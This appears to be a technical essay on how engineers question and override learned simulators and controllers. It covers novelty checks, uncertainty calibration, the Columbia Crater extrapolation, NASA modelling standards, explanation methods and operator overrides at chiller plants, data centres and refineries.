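A novelty check tests whether a query resembles the training data. A common version divides each input by its spread in the data, measures the distance from the query to its nearest five or so records, and raises a flag if that distance is greater than it would be for, say, 95% of ordinary records. Lei and colleagues used such distances to show how far optimisers stray from the training data. Measuring distance is better than comparing each input with its own minimum and maximum, which would pass a cold day with a heavy load even if the records contained cold days and heavy loads but never both together.

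Distance checks can't detect a change in something that isn't among the inputs, such as scale building up inside a condenser. They can also miss a sharp change in behaviour. Outdoor temperatures of 38°F and 42°F are close together, but a plant may switch to free cooling between them. Tangsali and colleagues note that in a set of 150 car-crash simulations that varied the thickness of 33 parts, the hardest cases to predict were not necessarily the ones with unusual inputs.

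Distance from the records is also less useful for spotting a single extreme input when there are many inputs. With 62 independent inputs, a query that is ordinary in 61 of them and five standard deviations from the mean in the last is only about 10% further from a typical record than an ordinary query is. An engineer who knows which inputs matter most can give them more weight in the distance, or check them separately.

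A physics residual is the amount by which a simulator's output violates a known law. In steady operation, the heat leaving through a plant's cooling towers must roughly equal the heat picked up from the building plus the electrical energy the compressors add. If a simulator predicts 3,000 kW of cooling, 500 kW of compressor power and 3,100 kW of heat leaving, then 400 kW is unaccounted for. An engineer can detect this error without knowing the right answer, so the check works even in conditions nobody has tested.

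An energy-balance check can't detect an output that is wrong but balanced. If the true compressor power is 500 kW and the simulator predicts 600 kW, the residual is still zero if it also predicts 3,600 kW leaving through the towers. The check also requires the simulator to output every term in the balance. The chiller networks returned only the extremes of most quantities, and extremes that occur at different moments need not balance.

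Designers can also correct the surrogate's output. Lei and colleagues use its predicted airflow as the starting guess for a Newton–Krylov solver, which computes how far the flow violates the equations, corrects it, and repeats until the violation is negligible. When they optimised wing sections this way, each generation of designs took about one-fifteenth of the time it took with the conventional solver. The final answer is as good as the conventional solver's, but satisfying the equations doesn't show that they describe the real wing.

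### How the error bars hold up on new shapes

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA tested three methods on surrogates that predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface. They trained only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars. They also multiplied each method's standard deviations by factors fitted on another 100 fastbacks to match the actual errors more closely. The table gives the percentage of surface predictions that fell within a nominal 95% interval.

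| Method | Fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, rescaled | Notchbacks, rescaled | Estates, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 94.7 |

Even on familiar cars, the raw spread of an ensemble had to be multiplied by 2.6 to 3.4 to serve as an error bar, and the dropout spread by 3.6 to 5.0. If the chiller program's ten networks were similarly overconfident, its safety margin of one standard deviation was smaller than it appeared. The Gaussian process did better before any scaling, mainly because of a separately learned estimate of the leftover error, which made up most of its standard deviation. Its dependence on distance mattered less.

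After rescaling, coverage remained good on the new body styles, especially with the ensemble. Recognising that a body style was new was harder. The researchers averaged the uncertainty over each car and measured how often a randomly chosen new-style car scored higher than a randomly chosen fastback. Notchbacks scored higher between 45% and 56% of the time, which is about chance level. Estates scored higher 88% of the time with the ensemble and 65% to 72% of the time with the other methods.

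The result was much worse for wing sections. The researchers trained the Gaussian process and dropout models on angles between the wing and the oncoming air of about −2.5° to 12.5°, then tested them up to about 2.5° beyond either end. With rescaled uncertainties, the typical error should equal one predicted standard deviation, but it was 4.7 standard deviations for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. The same ratio was 4.3 for the raw dropout intervals that covered only 51% of predictions on fastbacks. The dropout figure for wing sections makes that model look better than it is, because the model was already much less accurate within the training range and its accuracy had less room to fall.

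The distance-based part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty still distinguished unfamiliar angles from familiar ones 91% of the time, which made it useful as a warning. But it underestimated the error, so an engineer who used it only to widen the interval would have remained far too confident.

Car designers mostly care about total drag. None of the methods' drag uncertainties tracked the drag errors consistently enough for the researchers to rank the methods. One reason is that a score meant to distinguish between cars can't reflect a bias they all share. The ensemble's drag uncertainty also changed by a factor of 15 to 22 when the researchers added up the uncertainties at each surface point as if they were independent, instead of computing drag separately from each network's complete prediction.

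These three datasets come from one research group, and comparable evidence is scarce. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) tests ways of adapting surrogates to new conditions on industrial design tasks, and reports finding no earlier systematic benchmark of this kind for physics simulations. The conformal studies of neural operators and of car aerodynamics report coverage near 90% for cases like those used in calibration. Both caution that the guarantee depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the car study proposes adding a novelty score.

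### Columbia and the Crater equation

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the wing's heat protection would survive the return. For the heat-resistant tiles they used Crater, an equation that engineers had calibrated on impact tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed it in its report:

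p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ^0.27 · (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth of the damage; L, d and ρ are the projectile's length, diameter and density; V is a component of its velocity; V\* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating; and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density.

The test projectiles had volumes of up to 3 cubic inches. The Board's best estimate for the foam was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest projectile. Yet the foam exceeded only one of the four stated limits on the equation's inputs. Its diameter was 6 inches and the maximum was 2, but its density, velocity and length-to-diameter ratio were all within range. Crater still calculated a depth for the foam, as it did for small pieces of ice.

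The predicted depth was greater than the thickness of the tile, which suggested that hot gas might burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this for two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as conservative. The equation also left out a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile.

Tests had shown that Crater was conservative for small pieces, but nobody knew whether it would also be conservative for a piece 400 times larger, so the argument from conservatism doesn't hold. The Board concluded that Crater is conservative within its validated limits and that its precision outside them is unknown. The argument from the dense layer was better because it concerned the physics, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop such a large piece.

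The Board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, are that the foam critically damaged the leading edge of the wing. Crater didn't cover the leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon rather than tile, so the accident doesn't simply show that the engineers should have believed Crater. For the leading edge, the analysts used a similar algorithm calibrated in 1984 with ice projectiles. It indicated that impacts at more than 15 degrees would penetrate, and one reconstruction of the foam's path put the impact at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were uneasy about this extrapolation, but nobody did a further analysis.

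The engineers should have treated both results as unknown, which would have made it urgent to look at the wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. The analysts never fully presented their assumptions and uncertainty to the managers. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

Crater was used partly because it gave results quickly. Other computer codes could handle a wider range of projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because of the time needed to match their results to test data. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before, had reservations about applying it to the foam, and did not consult more experienced colleagues.

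### What credibility standards demand

NASA wrote its modelling standard, NASA-STD-7009, partly in response to the Board's findings. The current edition, 7009B, dates from March 2024 and covers any model that supports decisions that may significantly affect human safety or a mission's success. The people responsible for the model must record its purpose, its permissible uses and the conditions under which it has been validated. Before each new use, they must compare it with the permissible uses.

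If a model is used outside its permissible uses or validated domain, the standard requires a warning attached to the results that states what kind of limit was exceeded, by how much, and how this is likely to affect the results. Reports to decision-makers must also give the uncertainty as a number or in words, or state clearly that no estimate exists. They must list the qualifications of the people who ran the model, and the standard recommends that they include dissenting technical opinions.

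These rules would have required the Crater result for Columbia to carry a label stating that the foam was 400 times the tested volume. The standard requires people to assess and report a model's level of credibility, but it sets no minimum and leaves decision-makers to judge whether the level is high enough.

These rules are awkward to apply to a simulator that is retrained often. Under the standard, people should renew their records whenever the model or the real system changes, and the chiller team retrained its networks every day. A plant that followed the standard with such a simulator would need to automate much of the validation. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on artificial-intelligence models to the handbook that accompanies the standard.

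The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards on verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match reality) and uncertainty. Its overview of them lists none specific to machine learning (ASME, 2026). The current edition of VVUQ 10, which covers solid mechanics, dates from 2019. VVUQ 20, which covers fluid flow and heat transfer, dates from 2009, and the standards seller Accuris lists it as reaffirmed in 2021. The VVUQ 20 method takes account of errors in both the simulation and the measurements, but it estimates accuracy only for a specified variable at a specified validation point, and an optimiser's choice will rarely be one of those points.

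Under VVUQ 40, written for medical devices, the evidence for a model should be in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. This principle transfers well to learned simulators. It means that a surrogate that only shortlists car shapes for the solver needs less evidence than a simulator that sets a hospital's chilled-water temperature unattended.

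### What a display should show outside the range

NASA's three items (which limit, by how much, and with what consequence) are a good basis for a screen as well as a report. For a chiller plant, a useful message might read: "Outdoor temperature 31°F. Coldest tested: 44°F. Free cooling may be active, and the accuracy of the power prediction is unknown." A single confidence score would leave out these details and do little to help an operator decide whether the unfamiliar input matters.

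The display should omit the usual error bar next to such a message, or label it as valid only within the tested range. An interval calibrated on tested conditions has no known coverage outside them, and on the wing sections even intervals that widened with unfamiliarity were much too narrow. The nearest tested conditions and the error measured there give the operator a real basis for comparison. Operators may still ignore a well-designed warning.

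The message also needs to name an alternative. A designer, for example, can send the shape to the solver. The chiller program handed control back to the Sequence of Operations when no candidate passed its constraints, and engineers could have it do the same when a novelty check fails. They would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a check set to flag the most unusual 5% of ordinary conditions would go off about 14 times each day in a program that makes 288 decisions a day, even if nothing new had happened.

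## What-if questions, sensitivity tests and explanations

An error bar and a novelty warning help an engineer judge how much to doubt a prediction, but they don't show why the program recommended one setting over another, or what would happen if the operator chose differently. Interrogation, which means questioning a simulator to find out whether to follow its recommendation, therefore includes four more questions.

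| Question | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| What happens if I do something else? | Changes the action, keeps the current conditions, and predicts again (a what-if query) |
| What drives this result? | Measures how much each input affects the prediction (sensitivity analysis or attribution) |
| Why this action and not that one? | Compares the scores of the two actions and checks both against every constraint |
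| What would have to change for the advice to reverse? | Varies the conditions until the program recommends something else |

What engineers learn from an explanation depends on what they ask. In the earlier example with three candidates, the program discarded the one with the lowest predicted power because its pessimistic estimate of the water temperature was 0.2°F over the limit. An engineer who asked only what drives the power prediction would not learn why that candidate was discarded.

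### What-if queries and cause

To run a what-if query on the chiller networks, an engineer would keep the 50 sensor values, change one of the 12 settings, and rerun the networks. The result is the difference between the new predictions and the original ones. With a simulator that predicts many steps ahead, the engineer must also specify how the settings are controlled after the change. Raising a setpoint and holding it is a different question from raising it and letting the controller replan five minutes later.

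A predicted difference can be more accurate than either prediction, because an error common to both cancels out. Suppose three networks predict 500, 520 and 540 kW for the present setpoint, and 492, 513 and 531 kW for a warmer one. The predictions for each setpoint differ by up to 40 kW, but the predicted savings are 8, 7 and 9 kW. To find out how closely the networks agree on the saving, the engineer should calculate it for each network first and then compare the results. The standard deviation of the savings is 1 kW, compared with about 20 kW for the predictions at either setpoint.

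Agreement does not make the answer causal, though. A network learns E[y | s, a], the average result y in records with sensor values s and action a, but the engineer needs E[y | s, do(a)], the average result if somebody deliberately sets the action to a. The two differ when something unmeasured affects both the choice of action and the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators switch on an extra cooling-tower fan on humid days, and that no sensor measures humidity. Humidity adds 35 kW to the plant's power use and the fan saves 15 kW, so the records show 520 kW on dry days without the fan and 540 kW on humid days with it. Asked what would happen if the fan were switched on, a network trained on these records predicts that power use would rise by 20 kW, when it would actually fall by 15 kW. Testing the network on held-out records won't reveal the mistake, because the operators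 had the same habit on those days.

One way to get a causal answer is to train the model on records in which the action varied for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the result. The chiller program's random experiments, which make up 5% of its decisions, help provide such records. Getting them is easier for designers who use surrogates, because they choose the inputs for the solver runs, normally with a sampling plan that varies each input independently. The surrogate's answer to a what-if question then estimates how a change would affect the solver's output, though not necessarily how it would affect the real object.

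The other way is to build the causal link into the simulator. For example, the power of an ideal pump in a closed circuit rises with the cube of the flow, so cutting the flow by 10% cuts the pump's power by about 27%. A simulator that contains this law can predict how a change in flow would affect the pump's power, even if the flow never varied in the records. Specifying only which settings may affect which predictions is weaker, because the simulator must still learn the size of each effect from the data.

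### Previewing several futures

A person who sees only one proposed action may not think to ask about others. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes "simulation-in-the-loop" collaboration, in which people look through several simulated futures before committing to an action. The proposal is meant for AI agents built on large language models, which carry out long tasks and usually ask a person to approve or correct one step at a time.

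He and Lim give the example of a trip through several cities. The agent proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, and a traveller who sees nothing else might approve it. Their proposed interface also shows the traveller that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids this risk but costs $50 more, and that a different airport offers more options. The designer has to decide how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show, and in how much detail. He and Lim acknowledge that language models may produce unrealistic futures, that near-identical alternatives waste attention, and that comparing futures is hard work.

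The proposal has no experimental support yet. It comes from a perspective paper that describes an imagined scenario and reports no user tests. A chiller plant would be a more promising place to try it than travel booking, because the program already predicts the consequences of every candidate setting. An interface could show the recommended setting beside the current one, the one given by the old rules, and a few clearly different alternatives.

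Two problems from earlier sections would remain. The chiller networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, so they could not show how a choice would affect the evening. And if the interface showed the candidates with the best scores, the predictions for them would tend to be too favourable. No search selected the present setting, so its prediction would not have this bias, and the setting would look worse by comparison than it is.

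### Unit tests for a model of a plant

A what-if query can also test the simulator itself, if somebody knows roughly what the answer should be. Luo and colleagues built a large set of such tests for the chiller plant because their early networks ignored the proposed actions. They called these unit tests, the programming term for small automatic checks on one piece of a program. Each test took four steps.

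1. Experts named a relationship they were confident of, for example that running too many chillers at a low cooling load wastes energy.
2. The team measured the relationship in past records, comparing only similar conditions. With the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (a measure that takes account of humidity) between 55 and 60°F, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, and less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat.)
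3. The team took one recorded situation, changed a single setting, left every other input alone, and had the model predict again.
4. The team compared the predicted change with the expected one.

In one test, the team moved the chillers' 42°F setpoint up and down by 0.5°F and computed the relative change in energy use predicted by each of several candidate models. They could then see which model came closest to the expected change.

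The team eventually had a few dozen relationships and generated tests from them automatically, which produced too many results to read one by one. So they combined the results into a single score:

score = average over relationships r of [average over situations of |predicted change − expected change| / nᵣ].

Dividing by nᵣ puts different quantities on a common scale. For most relationships, nᵣ was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose it by hand because most of the variation in energy use comes from the weather. Lower scores are better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

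A model that fails these tests can have almost the same mean squared error, the usual measure, as one that passes. Suppose that raising a setpoint by 0.5°F saves 6 kW, and that only one record in 20 has the higher setpoint. Model X has learned this effect and has a mean squared error of 100, or a typical error of 10 kW. Model Y is the same but ignores the setpoint. Its mean squared error is 100 + 36/20 = 101.8, or a typical error of 10.1 kW, which is too small a difference to reject it. The unit test reveals the problem because Y predicts no change where X predicts the 6 kW saving.

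When the team gave the networks fewer inputs, the predicted changes came much closer to the expected ones, although mean squared error sometimes rose. A team that judged models only by mean squared error would have rejected some of these improvements.

Unit tests have limits too. They cover only relationships that somebody thought of. The expected size of each effect comes partly from past records, so an unmeasured cause could distort the test as well as the model. A test that moves a setpoint by 0.5°F is weak evidence about a move of 3°F. The average score can also hide a serious failure, so a team should look at the worst results as well. If 29 relationships score 0.1 and one scores 1.0, the average is only 0.13.

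### Three explanations of one prediction

Suppose a surrogate of a small plant has two inputs, the cooling load and the number of chillers running, and predicts these values for power in kilowatts.

| | One chiller | Two chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Light load (200 tons) | 200 | 240 |
| Heavy load (800 tons) | 600 | 520 |

The load is heavy, and the program recommends two chillers with a predicted power of 520 kW.

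*Partial dependence* shows the average effect of one input. The second chiller adds 40 kW at light load and saves 80 kW at heavy load. If the two loads are equally common, the average prediction is 400 kW with one chiller and 380 kW with two, so partial dependence shows only a 20 kW saving. An engineer can see both effects by drawing a separate line for each case, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve.

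*Feature attribution* divides one prediction among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts from the average prediction, here 390 kW, and reveals the inputs one at a time:

- If the load comes first, the expected power goes from 390 to 560 kW, and the number of chillers then brings it to 520. The load contributes +170 and the chillers −40.
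- If the number of chillers comes first, the expected power goes from 390 to 380 kW, and the load then brings it to 520. The chillers contribute −10 and the load +140.

Averaging the two orders gives +155 kW for the load and −25 kW for the chillers, which together with the 390 make 520. For n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S is the set of inputs already revealed and v is the expected prediction given those inputs. The −25 kW is not what the second chiller is saving now, which is 80 kW. It measures the chiller's contribution relative to an average over other situations, so an operator who wants to know whether to switch the chiller off needs a what-if query instead.

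A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in conditions that would change the outcome. If the predicted effect of the second chiller changes linearly from +40 kW at 200 tons to −80 kW at 800 tons, it crosses zero at 400 tons. The explanation is then that the program would recommend one chiller if the load were below 400 tons. With many inputs, there are many such changes, and somebody has to define "smallest" and rule out changes that can't happen.

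### Explanations describe the surrogate

All three methods analyse the surrogate, so their results can be wrong about the physical system. Suppose the plant's old rules always ran one chiller at light load and two at heavy load. The records then contain only two of the four cases in the table, and the surrogate's predictions for the other two are guesses. The attribution above used all four predictions, so it depends partly on those guesses.

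If an analyst averages only over the combinations that occur, the average prediction is 360 kW. Revealing either input alone raises it to 520 kW, so the two inputs split the 160 kW increase and each gets +80 kW. Running the second chiller now appears to add 80 kW, although if the surrogate is right, switching it off would also add 80 kW. This is why Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, say that analysts should report which distribution they averaged over.

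Equally accurate surrogates can also give different explanations. A surrogate that uses only the load and one that uses only the number of chillers would both fit the two recorded cases perfectly, but each would attribute everything to its own input. Saves and colleagues call this the Rashōmon effect and propose comparing the attributions of several surrogates to detect it. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because surrogates trained on the same records can share a fault.

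Their aircraft example was the fuel use of DRAGON, a concept for a hybrid-electric airliner with many small fans. The simulator took 2 to 5 minutes to evaluate each of 1,000 designs, which differed in 12 variables. A surrogate trained on 300 of them had an error of 1.42% on the other 700. The fans' pressure ratio and the sweep of the wing affected fuel use most. Fuel use fell as the sweep increased to about 30°, then rose with further sweep.

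The position of the gas turbines had only a moderate effect, but the researchers think their simulator, which uses simplified equations, probably understates it. No analysis of the surrogate could have shown this, because the surrogate learned from that simulator.

A Shapley attribution takes thousands of evaluations for each prediction, and even 1,000 runs of the DRAGON simulator would take 33 to 83 hours. A designer who doubts an explanation can compare two particular designs with only two runs, which take 10 minutes or less.

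Plants are harder to explain than designs because their inputs are highly correlated and they change over time. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that standard explanation methods struggle with both. For example, today's water temperature partly reflects earlier setpoints, so an effect attributed to temperature may be due to an earlier action. Testing whether explanations lead people to better decisions requires separate experiments on people.

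### Reading and steering a simulator's internals

The methods above use only a simulator's inputs and outputs. Some researchers look inside large physics models instead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. Midway through its computation, GraphCast represents each of 40,962 points on the globe with a list of 512 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so they trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate each list as a combination of at most 32 patterns from a dictionary of 4,096.

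Some of these patterns, called features, matched things that meteorologists recognise. One was active around tropical cyclones, and two others followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Others followed GraphCast's own computing grid, which may indicate a design flaw. The best cyclone feature was an imperfect detector, with an F1 score of 0.48 (1 means no misses and no false alarms), compared with 0.01 for the best single number.

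A feature can be active during cyclones without contributing to the forecast. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, tested for this difference by taking videos in which an object rolls left and pushing the network's internal values towards "right". This reversed the motion in some videos, while a control push towards "left" reversed none. The network must therefore use something in the direction of the first push to produce the motion.

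MacMillan and Ouellette ran a similar test on a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, multiplying the cyclone feature by values from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step. Larger values gave a stronger storm and smaller values a weaker one. With moderate changes, wind and pressure stayed in the balance that physics requires around the eye of a hurricane. The largest increase made the storm grow beyond physical limits. The researchers leave open whether the balance held because of what GraphCast has learned about cyclones or because later layers repaired the disturbance. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) has since extended the study of cyclone features to all 16 layers of GraphCast's processor.

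In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a model trained on simulations of many different physical systems. They took the model's average internal values for flows with vortices and subtracted the average for smooth flows. Adding this difference during new predictions produced vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it removed vortices. The removal alone would have been weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from each moment to the next, and an intervention that stopped all change would also have kept the flow smooth. The same difference also produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where there is no fluid to rotate.

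Fear and colleagues regard the physical realism of steered results as an open problem. A flow far from forming a vortex needed strong steering, which distorted its pressure and velocity. Some concepts also do not correspond to a single internal direction. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) needed about 20 coordinated internal directions to steer the direction of motion to within about 12° of a target. With one to five, the error stayed above 50°.

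Steering is more useful to the developers of a simulator than to an engineer checking a recommendation. It can reveal what a network has learned, including patterns it should not have learned. But it changes the network's internal values, whereas an engineer wants to know the effect of an action such as opening a valve. Neither the GraphCast study nor the Walrus study tested whether steering helps anyone catch a bad recommendation.

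### Advice that states what would reverse it

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice delegated to an AI system should come with the condition that would have changed it, in a form a third party can test. Otherwise, nobody can tell from the record whether the choice depended on the circumstances. The paper is about AI agents, mainly ones that write software, but the idea also suits a simulator's recommendations.

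In the earlier example with three candidates, the program recommended C, a small change from the current settings. It would have recommended A, with warmer chilled water, if the temperature limit had been 45.2°F instead of 45°F, or if the weight on doubt had been two-thirds or less instead of 1. An operator who knows the limit has some slack can act on this.

People trying to write a reversal condition easily write down the consequence of a mistake instead. For example, "If C is too cautious, the plant will use 35 kW more than it needs" describes the effect of the mistake but includes nothing to check. Lumbroso audited ten reversal conditions from his own practice and found that all ten stated consequences.

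Lumbroso also proposes a test in which a reader who took no part in the decision sees only the record and predicts whether the choice would change under some altered circumstance. Somebody then runs the same AI system afresh, without the record, on both the original task and the altered one, and compares the result with the prediction. Some alterations should be irrelevant, as a control. He has not yet run this test, and has not shown that such records improve oversight.

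A search over a learned simulator should be easier to test than a language model because, apart from deliberate randomness, it gives the same result for the same inputs. The chiller program also had to reach each decision within a minute. An engineer can therefore find the reversal conditions by rerunning the search, varying one input at a time until the recommendation changes. With 100,000 candidates, the best two will often differ by only a fraction of a degree, so the software should report only reversals that matter to an operator, such as a different number of pumps, and favour conditions that the operator can observe.

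These conditions describe the program correctly even when the simulator is wrong about the plant. To guard against simulator error, the advice also needs a condition that can be checked against plant measurements. For C, with a predicted power of 535 kW and a standard deviation of 10 kW, it could read: "If average power over the next 15 minutes exceeds 555 kW, return to the previous settings and check the model."

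## Ways of overriding a recommendation

An engineer who still doubts a recommendation after questioning it can override it. An override is any human act that stops, changes or limits the recommendation's effect. A person can refuse the recommendation, edit it, restrict what the program may do, switch to a fallback, or stop the process.

### What each kind of override requires

The examples in the table are for the chiller plant.

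| Act | Example | What the person must know | Time available | Who should be able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keep the present settings | Whether the present settings are still safe | Until the program sends the command | Operator on shift |
| Edit | Accept the new fan speed but keep the old water flow | The predicted result of the edited combination | Enough to run the simulator again | Operator on shift, within agreed bounds |
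| Tighten limits | Lower the maximum water temperature from 45 to 44°F | What else the new limit will change, and when to lift it | Any time before the decisions it should affect | Whoever answers for the limits |
| Switch to a fallback | Return control to the Sequence of Operations | Whether the old rules can handle the plant's present state | Minutes | Operator on shift, without asking anyone |
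| Stop | Shut down the chillers | That there is a danger, and that a stopped plant is safer | Sometimes seconds | Anyone who sees the danger |

Refusing a recommendation leaves the plant on settings that suited earlier conditions. If the building is warming up, those settings may soon let the water temperature go over its limit, so the operator should check the prediction for the existing settings too. The program will also tend to recommend almost the same thing five minutes later, because the sensor values have barely changed.

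Editing a recommendation is risky because the program chose the settings as a combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant draws 535 kW, and the program recommends faster tower fans and a lower condenser-water flow, for a predicted 520 kW. If faster fans alone would give 540 kW and lower flow alone 545 kW, an operator who accepted only one change would use more power than one who rejected both. An edit meant as a correction can also introduce an error. When the chiller program chose a 47°F setpoint to get 45°F water in the main pipe, a supervisor who changed the setpoint to 45°F would have made the water about 2°F colder than necessary.

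Tightening a limit affects every later decision, so it works even when the program acts too often for anyone to review each action. The search then finds the best action within the new limits, and that action may change settings the operator wasn't thinking about. At the chiller plant, if a new limit had left no permitted action, control would have returned to the old rules, so an operator could have switched off the learned controller by accident.

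When a fallback controller takes over, the plant may be in a state that the fallback might never have produced. If the learned controller has just switched a chiller off, the old rules may require it to run immediately, but the limit on how often a chiller may switch can prevent a restart. The learned controller's earlier actions also continue to affect the plant for a while. A sudden jump in setpoints can disturb the equipment, so the software should change them gradually.

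Stopping the plant requires the least diagnosis, but it is not always safe. A hospital or server room, for example, starts to heat up as soon as its cooling stops. Someone has to work out in advance which parts of a process can stop safely and who may restart them.

Operators often take over when the process is hardest to run. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), a trade article on model predictive control, points out that these controllers are not designed for abnormal situations, so operators still need to know the process. If the controller has done the routine work for months, operators may have had little recent practice.

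### Google's move from advice to direct control

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves, so they could reject or change any of them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the program, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

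The later system made a decision every five minutes. If an operator took two minutes to vet each one and enter the settings, the work would take 9.6 hours a day.

The system announced in 2018 sends its chosen actions directly to the data centre's control system. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. The program estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has little confidence.
2. It checks its chosen action against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system then checks the action again against its own constraints.
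3. Software continuously monitors whether the system is violating a constraint.
4. If it is, the system automatically moves to a neutral state.
5. The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes.
6. The program, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the equipment on site.
7. Conventional rules remain available as a backup.
8. A person can override the program at any time, and the override takes precedence.

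With this change, operators stopped judging individual recommendations and now control the system mainly by setting constraints beforehand and switching to the conventional rules when they see a reason to. This takes much less work but depends more on the written constraints. A second check adds protection only where the two lists of constraints differ, and neither check can enforce a constraint that nobody wrote down. Operators can leave automatic control at any time, but this helps only if they notice that something is wrong.

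The company reports that the improvement in cooling efficiency, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. It attributes the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The baseline is the sites' own performance before the program took control, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the gain. Nine months is also less than a full year, and the savings may vary by season, since one operator praised the program for using winter conditions to make colder water. Gamble and Gao don't compare direct control with the earlier advisory system, so we can't tell from their figures whether savings rose because people stopped vetting each action.

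The later chiller trials were better controlled, so their smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, are a safer guide to what another plant might save. They don't refute Google's 30%, because the buildings were different.

### Narrowed limits in refineries

Oil refineries and chemical plants have used model predictive control since about 1980. To build the model, engineers typically vary the plant's settings in a planned experiment, record how the plant responds, and fit a model to the data. The model is therefore a learned simulator, though usually a simple linear one. Many of these controllers work in two stages. An optimiser finds the most profitable steady settings within the limits, and a second program then plans a series of moves towards those settings.

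Industrial model predictive controllers are hard to follow because of their scale. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) describes a refinery unit in British Columbia whose controller has 44 inputs and 64 controlled quantities. Much of the profit comes from holding the plant at many limits at once, which is very difficult to do by hand. Operators can switch the controller off, leaving simpler controllers to hold each setpoint.

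*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) warns that an operator may switch the controller off whenever its actions are hard to understand, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. It also describes operators who do the opposite, handing all responsibility to the controller and blaming it for every problem.

A correct control move can look wrong, as in an example from a paper machine. Two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points, and a disturbance pushes both moistures off target. The second steam pressure then reaches its maximum. Two separate controllers would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second too high. The predictive controller uses the first steam pressure to help control both moistures, which makes the paper too dry at the first point.

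A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this can be the better result. Suppose the first moisture is on target, the second is 1 percentage point too high, and extra steam from the first section lowers both equally. If the controller minimises the sum of the squared errors and lowers both by u, that sum is

u² + (1 − u)²,

which is smallest at u = 0.5. Both moistures are then half a point off target, and the sum has fallen from 1 to 0.5. An operator who watches only the first moisture sees the controller push it away from its target.

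Operators also "clamp" particular quantities by narrowing their limits, often for a good reason such as a faulty sensor or an unusual local condition. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limits. Each wrongly clamped quantity can use up one of the settings that the controller could otherwise adjust to increase profit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controller can change a unit's feed rate and temperature. An extra 1% of feed earns 1 unit of profit, and an extra 1°F earns 2. Feed can rise by up to 4% and temperature by up to 3°F. Each 1% or 1°F also adds one unit of load to a compressor, which has 10 units to spare. The best move is to raise both settings to their limits, for a profit of 4 + 6 = 10.

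Suppose the compressor's sensor becomes unreliable, and an operator cautiously reduces the spare load from 10 units to 2. Raising the temperature adds more profit per unit of compressor load than raising the feed, so the best move is to raise the temperature by 3°F and cut the feed by 1%. This uses both units of spare load and yields a profit of 6 − 1 = 5. If nobody restores the limit after the sensor is repaired, the plant continues to lose half the benefit. Someone who sees only the cut in production may conclude that the model is wrong and switch off the controller, when the cause is the limit on compressor load.

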